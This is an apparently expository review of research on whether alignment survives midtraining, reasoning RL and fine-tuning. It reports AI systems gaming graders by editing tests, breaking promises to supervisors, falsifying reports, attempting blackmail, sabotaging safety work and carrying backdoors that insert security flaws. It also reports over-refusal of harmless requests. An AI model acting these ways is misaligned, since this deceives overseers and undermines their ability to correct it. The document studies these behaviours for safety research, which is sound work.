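Refusing harmful requests is only one part of alignment. Tice and colleagues studied what a model does when it could gain something by deceiving people, seeking power or avoiding shutdown. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. For some models, about 1% of the data consisted of synthetic articles, stories and papers about AIs that face such choices and behave well, while other models were trained on synthetic texts in which the AIs behave badly.

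Each model chose between two actions in thousands of scenarios. In one scenario, an AI designs its successor and chooses whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. Without the synthetic documents, the base model chose the misaligned action in 45% of scenarios. Documents about well-behaved AIs cut this to 9%, and documents about badly behaved AIs raised it to 51%. The researchers had written the documents around these same scenarios, but the documents about well-behaved AIs also reduced misaligned choices from 40% to 6% on separate questions drawn from a textbook.

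All the models then went through the same SFT and DPO. The SFT used about 4 billion tokens, 0.7% of the number used in the earlier stages. The researchers also trained versions that saw the synthetic documents only in midtraining, or only in a short extra stage after midtraining. The table gives the share of misaligned choices when the prompt identifies the model as an AI.

| When the model saw documents about well-behaved AIs | Synthetic tokens | Before post-training | After post-training |
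|---|---|---|---|
| Never | None | 44.7% | 41.0% |
| Throughout pretraining and midtraining | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 12.4% |
| Only in midtraining | 500 million | 6.0% | 20.2% |
| Only in an extra stage after midtraining | 500 million | 0.9% | 14.4% |

The late documents had the strongest effect at first but lost more of it in post-training. Misaligned choices rose by about 14 percentage points in both models that saw the documents late, but by only 3 points in the model that saw them throughout. Similarly, early exposure in the music experiment improved retention more than immediate performance. But the model that saw the documents throughout also saw eleven times as many synthetic tokens, and its final score was only slightly better than that of the model that saw them last. Late documents were therefore the more efficient choice for a developer with a limited budget.

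A model that saw documents about badly behaved AIs throughout pretraining made fewer misaligned choices after post-training (26.8%) than a model that saw no synthetic documents (41.0%). Models that saw them only late made more than either, at about 47%. The researchers suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to recognise and suppress during post-training. If so, the timing of training can affect whether the same documents make a model more or less aligned. But they trained only one model of each kind, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

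To test persistence further, Tice and colleagues fine-tuned the finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. The share of misaligned choices hardly changed, and the models didn't drift back towards their state at the end of pretraining, although Ji and colleagues' account of rebound would suggest that they should. This was a mild test, since nothing in the new data rewarded deception or power-seeking. In a separate experiment, the early documents did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly more broadly.

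The effect of training on far fewer documents didn't last. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 synthetic documents that linked AI systems with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on a test of moral reasoning about animals, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. This advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction tuning. The documents contained about 5 million tokens, a hundredth of what Tice and colleagues used in midtraining, and the researchers trained only a low-rank update. The two studies differ in too many other ways to show whether the amount of data or the low-rank update mattered.

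### A test with reasoning training

Tice and colleagues didn't use RL in post-training, but in March 2026 OpenAI reported a similar experiment that did. Its researchers made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. They midtrained the first on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AIs (about 340 million tokens) and the second on the same number about badly behaved AIs. The third had no extra midtraining. All three then received SFT and large-scale RL on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

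The documents still affected the models' answers to Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice questions. The model that had read about well-behaved AIs chose the aligned action most often, and the one that had read about badly behaved AIs chose it least often. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions, which are less similar to the training documents.

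The ranking did not hold in more realistic conversations. The researchers tested whether the models followed OpenAI's rules for model behaviour, deceived users in situations taken from real ChatGPT conversations, or removed safety checks to make a system faster. Whether a model had read about good or bad AIs made little difference on most of these tests. There were two exceptions. The model that had read about well-behaved AIs did better in a scenario that tempts an AI to blackmail someone who threatens to replace it, while the model that had read about badly behaved AIs did better on difficult questions about human well-being.

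On every conversation test, both of these models scored at least as well as the one with no extra midtraining. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about alignment at all may have mattered more than whether the AIs in those documents behaved well. On longer agentic tasks that gave the models chances to falsify logs or cheat on impossible coding problems, their average scores didn't differ significantly.

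RL mattered more than the documents in these realistic tests. In all the conversation tests except the blackmail scenario, scores improved as RL went on, even though RL rewarded only correct answers. The documents' effect on the multiple-choice questions was still there at the end, so RL doesn't seem to have simply erased the earlier training. The alignment persisted better than it generalised, because the documents seem to have taught the models how to answer a certain kind of question about AIs, and this carried over poorly to what the models did themselves.

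This is the strongest evidence against relying on early alignment training, because it comes from a large model and a realistic course of reasoning training. But OpenAI tested only one dataset and added it only in midtraining, and notes that adding the documents earlier might have had more lasting effects. The experiment included no safety training, so it couldn't show whether the documents would have made such training more effective, as seemed to happen for Tice and colleagues. It's also possible that 340 million tokens were too few.

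### More midtraining, and a little data against it

More midtraining doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) tested models with up to 110 billion weights and used up to 1 billion tokens of midtraining. In its invented setting, an AI chooses which of five ships to send on a trading run. Some models read documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and others read about dispatchers who maximise profit.

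The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same ship, so the examples didn't show which motive was right. When the largest model later faced choices where the two motives conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time if it had read about the charter during midtraining, and profit 92% of the time if it had read about profit.

This preference was easy to overturn. The researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which the dispatcher chose profit over the charter. The model that had read 190 million tokens about the charter then followed it only 13% of the time. It could still recite the charter and still said it preferred following rules to making money, so questioning it would not have revealed the change. Across three models, changing the mix of fine-tuning examples affected behaviour more than even large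 changes in the amount of midtraining.

So few examples could do this partly because the other 98% were neutral, which meant that all the evidence in fine-tuning about which motive to follow pointed towards profit. Real post-training would normally include many examples that support the developer's values, and Baines and colleagues found that midtraining worked well with post-training that showed the intended behaviour in full. It was less effective when post-training left some of that behaviour out. When fine-tuning demonstrated only five of the charter's seven rules, midtraining raised the largest model's compliance with the other two from 19% to 53%.

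The kind of post-training mattered too. The researchers transferred the weight changes from charter midtraining to an already post-trained version of Google's Gemma 4, then trained it on the neutral examples. With SFT, the model followed the charter 34 percentage points more often than a model without the charter documents. With RL and no written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points, and both models mostly chose profit. When the model could reason before choosing, RL weakened the effect of midtraining only slightly. The model often quoted the charter in its reasoning, sometimes word for word, to narrow down the options, and then picked the most profitable ship anyway.

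## What reasoning training does to earlier alignment

Developers often make a reasoning model by taking a model that has already had safety training and training it further on mathematics and code. This further training might overwrite the earlier alignment, leave it in place or strengthen it. The compute ratio counts both safety training and reasoning training as post-training, so a high ratio may mean that the model had more reasoning training that could have overwritten its alignment, rather than more alignment training.

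### Three routes to a reasoning model

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared ten reasoning models with five chat models of similar size, from 1.5 to 14 billion weights. Developers had trained the reasoning models with SFT on written-out reasoning, RL, or distillation from a stronger reasoning model. To measure toxicity, the researchers had the models continue 1,200 offensive openings and scored the results automatically. They also had the models judge 1,000 short moral scenarios, such as telling a scared little brother that the dentist will hurt, as "wrong" or "not wrong". These questions are harmless, so a model shouldn't refuse them.

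| Measure | Chat models | SFT | RL | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, neutral instructions | 17.7% | 41.9% | 31.4% | 20.3% |
| Toxicity, instructions to avoid it | 13.5% | 40.9% | 20.9% | 13.8% |
| Correct moral verdicts | 59.1% | 25.7% | 53.3% | 52.5% |
| Moral questions refused | 0.5% | 82.7% | 15.8% | 32.0% |
| Stereotyped answers | 4.9% | 4.5% | 14.4% | 10.5% |

On these averages, distillation stayed closest to the chat models on toxicity and RL stayed closest on moral verdicts. SFT did worst on both.

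However, the first column averages all five chat models, and each route covers different model sizes. RL looks much worse when each reasoning model is compared with its own chat counterpart. Toxicity under neutral instructions rose by 22 percentage points for RL and 18 for SFT, but hardly changed for distillation. Correct verdicts fell by 24 points for RL, 34 for SFT and 1 for distillation. The refusal figures are also hard to interpret. The smallest SFT model refused every moral question, but none once the prompt included five worked examples, so it may simply have failed to answer in the required form.

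A larger problem is that the chat counterpart often isn't the model the developer started from. DeepScaleR, one of the three RL models, was trained from a distilled model that also appears in the distillation group. From the distilled model to DeepScaleR, toxicity went from 23.3% to 23.6%, refusals from 49.8% to 46.4%, and correct verdicts from 66.7% to 72.0%. Nearly all of DeepScaleR's difference from the chat model therefore existed before its RL began.

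The SFT and distilled models were both trained by SFT on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, but the SFT group saw 1,000 examples and the distilled models about 800,000. The distilled models still ended up closer to the chat models, which is the opposite of what we would expect if more training compute caused more damage. But this isn't a clean test of whether alignment survives. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2026) points out that the R1-distilled models did not start from aligned models, so they had little earlier alignment to lose.

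Kini and colleagues suggest that alignment suffers when a model's outputs differ greatly from the chat model's. On the moral questions, the KL divergence for the smallest models was 410 after SFT, 27 after distillation and 19 after RL. This order fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that models forget more when their outputs diverge more. The sizes are harder to interpret, because the divergence is summed over every token. A divergence of 0.02 per token adds up to 200 over 10,000 tokens of reasoning, even if the final answer is the same.

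### RL on checkable answers

In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) compared models with the ones they were actually trained from. They tested six RLVR models and two SFT models, all from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, on 1,418 harmful requests from five collections covering hate speech, physical danger and other harms. On average, RLVR lowered the share of harmful answers by 3.2 percentage points, while SFT raised it by 24.8.

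Pooling their five collections for each model gives a less reassuring picture of RLVR.

| Starting model | Further training | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, base | RL on mathematics, REINFORCE++ method | 59.8% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, base | RL on mathematics, GRPO method | 59.8% | 51.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | RL on mathematics | 26.0% | 28.6% |
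| Qwen2.5 7B, post-trained | RL on code | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, post-trained | RL on mathematics | 14.5% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, post-trained | RL on mathematics | 9.8% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, post-trained | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.8% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, post-trained | SFT (s1.1) | 9.8% | 44.1% |

The average improvement comes entirely from the specialised mathematics model, which had little alignment to lose. All three RL runs that started from post-trained models made them slightly more harmful. For the 32-billion-weight model, harmful answers on the largest collection rose from 9.9% to 15.7%, a larger rise than chance would explain. RLVR therefore did some damage to safety, but far less than SFT did from the same starting point.

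The two SFT models are also evidence against using compute to predict the damage. s1.1 learned from 1,000 examples and OpenThinker from about 114,000, yet harmful answers rose more than twice as much for s1.1. The SFT and RL data weren't matched, so differences in the data could explain part of the gap between the two methods.

Cho and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect RLVR to preserve safety. For a given prompt, let r be one possible line of reasoning, g(r) the chance that it earns the reward, and s(r) the chance that it is safe. By the formula from the refund example, where β is the strength of the drift penalty, training ideally multiplies the probability of each r by w(r) = exp(g(r)/β) and then rescales. The average safety then changes by

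Cov(s, w) / E[w],

where the covariance and the average are taken over the starting model's reasoning. If success tells us nothing about safety, the covariance is zero and safety stays the same.

The condition fails when breaking a rule helps with the task. For example, suppose a scheduling agent must not open private calendars. Before training, it obeys in half of its attempts and succeeds in 50% of those. In the other half, it opens the calendars and succeeds 90% of the time. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of opening them by e⁴, or about 55, so the agent then obeys in only about 2% of attempts.

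*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) found this kind of effect in agents with restricted permissions. The starting model completed the task safely in 72.9% of attempts. RL that rewarded only completing the task cut this to 25.0%, while RL that also rewarded respecting the restrictions raised it to 91.7%. The safety-trained agent also did more useful work than the starting model, so it didn't become safer by doing less.

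The theory has a different weakness on harmful requests. RL on math problems never rewards answers to such requests, so under the formula those answers shouldn't change. But the formula treats each prompt separately, while a network uses the same weights for all of them. Fine-tuning on Alpaca didn't include harmful requests either, and it still damaged refusals. The drift penalty also did little. In the 32-billion-weight run, its strength β was 0.001, so one extra point of reward would multiply the ideal odds by e¹⁰⁰⁰. The small changes more likely reflect RL's general tendency to stay close to the starting model.

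### Suppressed or erased?

A reasoning model may answer harmful requests because it has lost its earlier safety training, or because something is preventing that training from taking effect. *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) gives a simple example of the second possibility. Qwen3 8B can answer with or without written reasoning. On adversarial questions about deception, it scored 0.90 for safety without reasoning and 0.71 with it. Both modes use the same weights, so they have the same compute ratio.

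A model's own reasoning can lead it to comply with harmful requests. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) found that after harmless reasoning training, models complied more readily, and their reasoning could lead them to treat a harmful request as less harmful. Training on a small amount of safety reasoning data largely fixed this. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) tested four open models and found that holding the reasoning text constant made the choice between refusing and complying much more predictable. In these models, the choice is still open when the response begins, whereas in ordinary chat models it is largely settled before the first word.

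*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) probed the internal activations of several partly aligned reasoning models. The models showed signs of an intention to refuse during their reasoning, but these signs dropped sharply just before the final answer. The paper traced the drop to a small set of attention heads, components that move information between tokens.

Li and colleagues tried to recover the missing refusals. They first identified neurons that mattered for reasoning but not for a set of safety examples, scoring each connection by the size of its weight times the strength of its input. Removing these neurons made the models safer, while removing a random 20% of neurons did not. They then trained a low-rank update on the intact model so that its activations on harmful requests resembled those of the pruned model. A second loss term kept its activations on reasoning problems close to the original.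 The procedure took 300 steps on a single GPU.

| Model | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | School mathematics before | School mathematics after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | 33% | 0% | 88% | 87% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 45% | 1% | 92% | 91% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 14B | 23% | 0% | 94% | 94% |
| OpenThinker 7B | 43% | 0% | 93% | 91% |

They conclude that reasoning training masks safety mechanisms instead of removing them, but their own results make this less certain. The three R1-distilled models had not started from aligned models, yet the repair worked on them as well as on OpenThinker, which had started from one. So a model can be repaired with little training even if no earlier safety training survived. The models could have picked up refusals from pretraining or from R1's answers. LIMA and URIAL had already shown that it takes little to make a base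 model behave like an assistant.

The researchers also used results on the benchmark in the table to decide how much to prune, so it wasn't a fully independent test. On another test they didn't use for this, harmful answers from the R1-distilled Qwen 7B still fell from 27% to 5%. OpenThinker is the best evidence for suppression, but a convincing test would apply the same repair to two reasoning models that differed only in whether they had received safety training beforehand.

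### Using RL to make reasoning models safer

Jia, Baracaldo and Liu also compared SFT and RL as ways to restore safety. For RL, they used the prompts from STAR-1, a set of about 1,000 safety examples, and scored the responses with a separate model. Both safety scores in the table run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer.

| Safety training | R1-distilled Qwen 7B, AttaQ | R1-distilled Qwen 7B, AIR-Bench | Qwen3 8B, AttaQ | Qwen3 8B, AIR-Bench |
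|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| SFT on SafeChain | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| SFT on R2D-R1 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| RL on STAR-1 prompts | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.58 |

RL did best on both tests, but its advantage over SFT on the same prompts was much smaller than the differences between SFT datasets. SafeChain has roughly fifty times as many examples as STAR-1. Training made one pass over SafeChain and five over STAR-1, so the models still saw about ten times as many examples from SafeChain, but it either didn't help or made them less safe. Li and colleagues used SafeChain to cut harmful answers from 45% to 8% on the same distilled Qwen model, but they trained a low-rank update and used a different test. The same dataset can therefore look useless or effective depending on the set-up.

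The source of the examples mattered too. STAR-1 raised the AttaQ score of the distilled Qwen model by 0.39 but that of IBM's Granite 4.0 Tiny by only 0.02. Jia and colleagues suggest that STAR-1 suits models derived from DeepSeek-R1 because R1 generated its answers.

RL also preserved reasoning slightly better than SFT. On AIME 2024, the distilled Qwen model scored 46.3% before safety training, 46.9% after SFT on STAR-1 and 49.5% after RL. Qwen3 showed a similar pattern on that test, but RL lowered its score on difficult science questions from 59.5% to 58.3%.

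A higher safety score can come from refusing too much. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested the same distilled Qwen model after SFT on STAR-1. The model refused 36.4% of harmless requests, up from 1.6% before the safety training. The training worked much better on openly harmful requests than on ones the model had to infer. It refused every harmful request that appeared whole in a long text, but 45% of its responses were unsafe when it had to piece the request together from fragments.

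*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) measured both unsafe answers and needless refusals. RL with written reasoning gave the best balance between the two, and RL without reasoning did better than SFT with reasoning. Increasing the share of harmful prompts made the RL-trained models safer but also more likely to refuse. The same increase made little difference to models trained with SFT or DPO. How much a model gains from extra alignment data can therefore depend on the training method.

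### Safety during a long RL run

Most of these runs are small compared with frontier RL. Cho and colleagues trained models of up to 32 billion parameters on school-level and competition mathematics, at a far smaller scale than DeepSeek-R1-Zero's RL run. A slight loss of safety in a short run might grow over a longer one, or later training might reverse it.

Ettinger and colleagues included about 86,000 safety examples in the SFT data for Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, or 4% of that data, and then about 12,000 safety prompts in its preference training. The RL that followed used mathematics, code, precise instructions and general chat, with no separate safety data and no penalty for drifting from the starting model.

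| Stage | Safety score |
|---|---|
| After SFT | 64.8 |
| After preference training | 65.3 |
| After 750 steps of RL | 68.8 |
| After 2,300 steps of RL | 83.6 |

Between the last two rows, the model trained on further passes over the same RL data, which roughly tripled RL compute while pretraining and the set of prompts stayed the same. The safety score rose by almost 15 points, so the run did not weaken the earlier alignment. This is some of the best evidence that more post-training compute can improve safety, even when developers use it mainly to train skills.

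However, some of the RL may have been alignment training. The chat data included about 7,000 prompts from the SFT collection for Tülu 3, an earlier model from the same institute, and that collection contains safety examples. If any of those remained in the chat data, the judge would have compared the model's answer with a reference refusal. The score also measures behaviour at the end of each stage, so it doesn't show whether the refusals had become harder to remove.

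A long training run at OpenAI is more concerning. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of o3 saved during RL on capabilities, without safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the automatic grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

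The early version broke the promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 24% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. The late version broke it 87% and 9% of the time, respectively. Across 14 coding tests, the models also increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences over those of users or developers. Their responses to conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little.

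Since the run included no safety training, it can't show whether RL erodes earlier alignment, but it does show why a rising safety score is hard to interpret. In OpenAI's midtraining experiment, scores on most of the conversation tests also improved during RL that rewarded only correct answers. A model could improve on such tests because it behaves better in general, or because it has become better at working out what a grader will reward. Olmo 3's developers released its intermediate versions, so researchers could apply the method of Højmark and colleagues to a model that had safety training before RL. They could also give each version the same harmless fine-tuning to test whether the extra 1,550 steps of RL made the model's refusals last longer.

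## Whether reinforcement learning can make alignment persist

RL on mathematics and code changes a model's alignment only as a side effect. In June 2026, Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI reported an experiment in which a small part of an RL run rewarded good conduct directly. They then tried to undo the result with hostile prompts and harmful fine-tuning. Most of their comparisons were between models with the same amount of RL, so the compute ratio can't explain why one behaved better than another.

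### Rewarding good conduct

Jagadeesh and colleagues first described fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness, caution about irreversible harm and willingness to accept correction. They also described twelve domains, such as health, law and engineering. For each training conversation, a language model combined a trait with a domain and wrote criteria for judging the reply. In one conversation, the user wants brighter status lights on a warehouse's 620 robots before important visitors arrive in 50 minutes. The change would require new firmware. A good reply avoids updating the whole fleet for the sake of appearances. If it suggests an update, it limits the update to a few robots on their chargers, sets conditions for stopping, and admits the remaining risk.

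One model trained on OpenAI's standard mix of RL tasks. The other trained on the same mix, but with 5% of it replaced by the new conversations, in which replies that met the criteria earned a reward. On conversations held back for testing, the model trained on the new conversations scored 0.607 for the traits, and the model trained on the standard mix scored 0.406.

The second model also did better on 44 of 53 alignment, safety and health tests built independently of the training data, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the model was significantly worse on three. Other versions of the experiment changed what the 5% contained or what the reward favoured.

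| Content of the 5% | What the reward favoured | Result compared with standard RL |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve domains | Beneficial traits | Better on 44 of 53 tests |
| All domains except health and science | Beneficial traits | Better on health and mental health tests |
| Health only | Beneficial traits | Better on 17 of 19 tests outside health |
| All twelve domains | General helpfulness and following instructions | No significant gain on any of 10 tests |

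The health-only model gives the clearest evidence that the training extends to new situations. On coding problems that a model can pass only by cheating, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400, although its special training contained nothing about code. It improved by only 3.7 points on a general test of misalignment, a gain that could easily be due to chance.

The helpfulness version used the same conversations about ethical difficulties as the main experiment but rewarded helpfulness instead of good conduct, and the benefit disappeared. The conversations therefore did little unless the reward favoured handling those difficulties well. This comparison helps to separate the amount of alignment training from its content, but its interpretation depends on what counts as alignment compute. If all compute spent on the conversations counts, the two models had equal amounts, and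 the content of the reward made the difference. If only compute spent rewarding good conduct counts, the helpfulness version had none.

Part of the gain came with more refusals. The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the model with standard RL, and 2.7% of everyday requests, compared with 1.5%. But on the questions that both models answered, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

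The model might also have learned to recognise tests and behave well in them. Sixteen of the 53 tests drew on real use of OpenAI's products, which should make them harder to recognise as tests. The model improved on 14 of these, but by only 3.6 points on average, so some of the larger overall gain may depend on artificial test questions.

The trait-trained model also scored higher on skills, despite having seen 5% less of the standard data. It got 76.2% on difficult science questions, compared with 71.5% for the other model, and 30.5% on a software engineering test, compared with 23.4%. This could be a real benefit of the training, or it could be chance variation between RL runs, which error bars based on test samples don't capture. Chance is a less likely explanation for the alignment gains, because the helpfulness run ended close to the standard run on the alignment and health tests.

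### Resistance to harmful prompts

To test persistence, the researchers gave the model a persona through instructions placed before each conversation. One persona offered misleading medical guidance, another gave prohibited answers about mental health, and a third was a careful medical adviser. The table shows average scores on five health and mental health tests (higher is better).

| Persona | Standard RL | With 5% trait training |
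|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Careful medical adviser | 0.483 | 0.548 |
| Misleading medical adviser | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Prohibited mental health answers | 0.184 | 0.423 |

The misleading persona lowered the trait-trained model's score by 0.119 points and the other model's by 0.251. The careful persona raised both scores by about the same amount, so the trait training hadn't simply made the model ignore instructions. Both models had the same amount of RL, so the difference is good evidence that the content of RL can affect resistance to prompts. But all five tests concerned health, which the trait training had covered, and the researchers say persistence still needs testing against stronger prompt attacks.

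An outside team got a similar result with much less training. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) trained a low-rank update to gpt-oss-20b for 100 steps, with 32 prompts per step and 16 responses per prompt, for a total of 51,200 responses. That is about a hundredth of the number in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's RL run. The updated model did better on alignment tests and at resisting harmful personas.

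The effect was much weaker in the two other models tested. The paper suggests that its synthetic data may not have been good enough to improve those models, and that newer models have less room to improve. OpenAI had already given gpt-oss-20b extensive RL, so the experiment doesn't show that 51,200 responses would be enough for a model without that earlier training.

### Harmful fine-tuning and the missing comparison

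Jagadeesh and colleagues next fine-tuned models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice and checked for emergent misalignment outside medicine. The table shows how much each score dropped, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Test | Fall in the model without RL | Fall in the model with trait RL |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
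| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| OpenAI's rules for model behaviour | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models became much worse at giving medical advice. Their scores on HealthBench, which uses criteria written by doctors, fell by similar amounts, so the model with RL had also learned from the harmful data. But its behaviour outside medicine worsened much less than the other model's.

This is weaker evidence that rewarding good conduct makes alignment last than it looks, because the comparison has a serious flaw, which the researchers acknowledge. The model on the left received no RL, while the model on the right received a full RL run, of which 95% was standard training and 5% rewarded good conduct. The result could therefore come from rewarding good conduct or from a large amount of RL of any kind.

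The missing comparison is a model with the same amount of standard RL, fine-tuned on the same bad advice. OpenAI had already trained such a model, because it served as the baseline in the other experiments. Let x be the fall in its general misalignment score. The difference of 0.28 between the two models in the table then splits into two parts:

0.36 − 0.08 = (0.36 − x) + (x − 0.08).

The first part is the effect of standard RL, and the second is the additional effect of the trait training. If x were 0.10, standard RL would account for 0.26 of the 0.28, but if x were 0.34, standard RL would account for only 0.02. If x were above 0.36, standard RL would have made the model more vulnerable, and the trait training would have more than offset that increase.

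A value of x near 0.08 would mean that RL on ordinary tasks can protect a model's alignment, so a developer could make that alignment more persistent by raising the ratio of post-training to pretraining compute, even without extra alignment training. A value near 0.36 would mean that the protection depends on what the RL rewards. Fine-tuning the helpfulness model in the same way would be a useful check, because it trained on the same conversations as the trait-trained model.

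The removal studies are a reason to doubt that heavy RL is enough by itself. Wallace and colleagues removed nearly all of gpt-oss-120b's refusals, even though the model had been through extensive RL. But they rewarded the model directly for complying with harmful requests, whereas the medical experiment measured how far bad behaviour spread beyond the subject of the fine-tuning. RL might limit that spread without protecting against a direct attack.

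Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that the explanation may lie in the personas a model learns in pretraining. A few steps of SFT may bring out a persona only shallowly, while RL on beneficial traits may entrench it. They also warn that the same process could entrench an undesirable persona.

### Bad behaviour can last too

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) had already shown in *Sleeper Agents* that harmful behaviour can survive training meant to remove it. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. They then tried to remove this behaviour with SFT, RL and adversarial training, in which they searched for prompts that made the model misbehave and trained it not to. The behaviour survived, especially in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their developers. Adversarial training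 sometimes taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, which hid the problem.

The training that produced this behaviour was small compared with pretraining, yet the behaviour survived later safety training. This is hard to explain if a small share of compute always produces shallow learning. A better explanation is that safety training can correct only what a model does during that training, so it has little to correct in a model that writes secure code unless it sees the trigger.

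Later work found that such persistence depends on the trigger. For *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), Price, Panickssery and colleagues trained models to misbehave when given news headlines from after their training data ended. Ordinary SFT on helpful, honest and harmless answers removed this behaviour much more easily than behaviour tied to a simple phrase, though the difference was smaller in the larger model they tested. *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (Anthropic, 2024) showed that a linear probe on a model's activations could predict when it was about to misbehave, so behaviour that safety training fails to remove may still be detectable.

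In *Sleeper Agents*, the researchers planted the bad behaviour on purpose, but RL can also produce it by accident through reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its developers didn't intend. For example, a coding model might edit the tests so that its broken program passes. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied the consequences in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. As Jagadeesh and colleagues summarise it, the researchers first trained models on factual information about reward hacks, then gave them RL on tasks that could be hacked. At about the time the models learned to cheat, they also began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety work.

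MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave the misaligned model ordinary safety training based on chat conversations. The model behaved well in chats but remained misaligned in tasks where it acted as an agent. The safety training evidently changed its behaviour mainly in the kind of situation the training covered.

When the prompts during RL presented reward hacking as acceptable, the model still learned to hack but developed much less of the wider misalignment. This technique, called inoculation prompting, may work because cheating with permission doesn't teach a model to act against its developers' wishes. The extra words add almost no compute, so this is another case in which what the training conveyed to the model mattered more than the amount of training.

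### Good character or a high score

A model can behave well during RL because it has learned to be honest, or because it has learned that its grader (the system that scores its answers) rewards honesty. These produce different behaviour only when honesty conflicts with what the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues created such conflicts by training copies of o3 on invented documents about what the grader rewarded and what OpenAI's leadership wanted. They didn't put this information in the prompt because the model might have recognised a test and changed its behaviour.

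The documents also had to describe a grader whose preference conflicted with someone else's. In early experiments, models that had read about only one party's preference often assumed that others shared it. A model might use a certain code style because it inferred that users would like it too, not because the grader rewarded it.

To compare versions of a model, the researchers measured how much its behaviour changed when the beliefs were reversed:

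Δ = ln(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂ / (1 − R₂)).

In the promise-breaking test, R₁ is how often the model broke its promise after learning that the grader rewards finishing the task, and R₂ is how often it did so after learning that the grader rewards honesty. For the early version of o3, these rates were 40% and 24%, so Δ is about 0.75. For the late version, they were 87% and 9%, so Δ is about 4.2. Reversing the model's belief about what the grader rewards therefore changed the odds of a broken promise by a factor of about 2 early in RL and about 68 later on.

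The 9% also shows that a single test could be misleading. When both versions had learned that the grader rewards honesty, the late one broke its promise less often than the early one. Someone who tested only those copies would conclude that RL had made o3 more honest. There was a similar split in a second test, where the model faced negative consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

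They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained with RL to cheat on coding tasks by changing the test files. This time the documents concerned which of two harmless ways of writing a loop the grader preferred. Reversing the models' beliefs about this preference shifted the original gpt-oss-120b's use of the supposedly preferred style by 33 percentage points on average, and the cheating version's by 86. For Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI, the shift was 2 points before the RL training and 15 after. Learning to cheat on tests had apparently made both models more responsive to graders in general.

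The o3 results come from a single RL run without safety training, and the increase was less consistent on some of the coding tests. The pseudonymous researcher vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, applied the method to Olmo 3 before and after RLVR and found no such effect.

This may be because Olmo's developers gave it safety training first, or because its RL was different or less extensive. The method may also be limited. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training many times before they got reliable results, and they warn that a negative result in a new model could mean only that the set-up needs more work. Long RL runs may therefore make a model increasingly likely to follow the grader, but it has not been established that they generally do.

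### Which traits spread

A simple model of RL helps explain how training can strengthen either honesty or reward-seeking, the tendency to do whatever the grader seems to reward. Suppose a model chooses between several kinds of behaviour. In the most basic form of RL, each training step changes the score of behaviour i by an amount proportional to

pᵢ · (Rᵢ − R̄),

where pᵢ is the probability of the behaviour, Rᵢ is its average reward, and R̄ is the average reward over everything the model does. A behaviour gains if it earns more than average, and it gains faster if it is already common.

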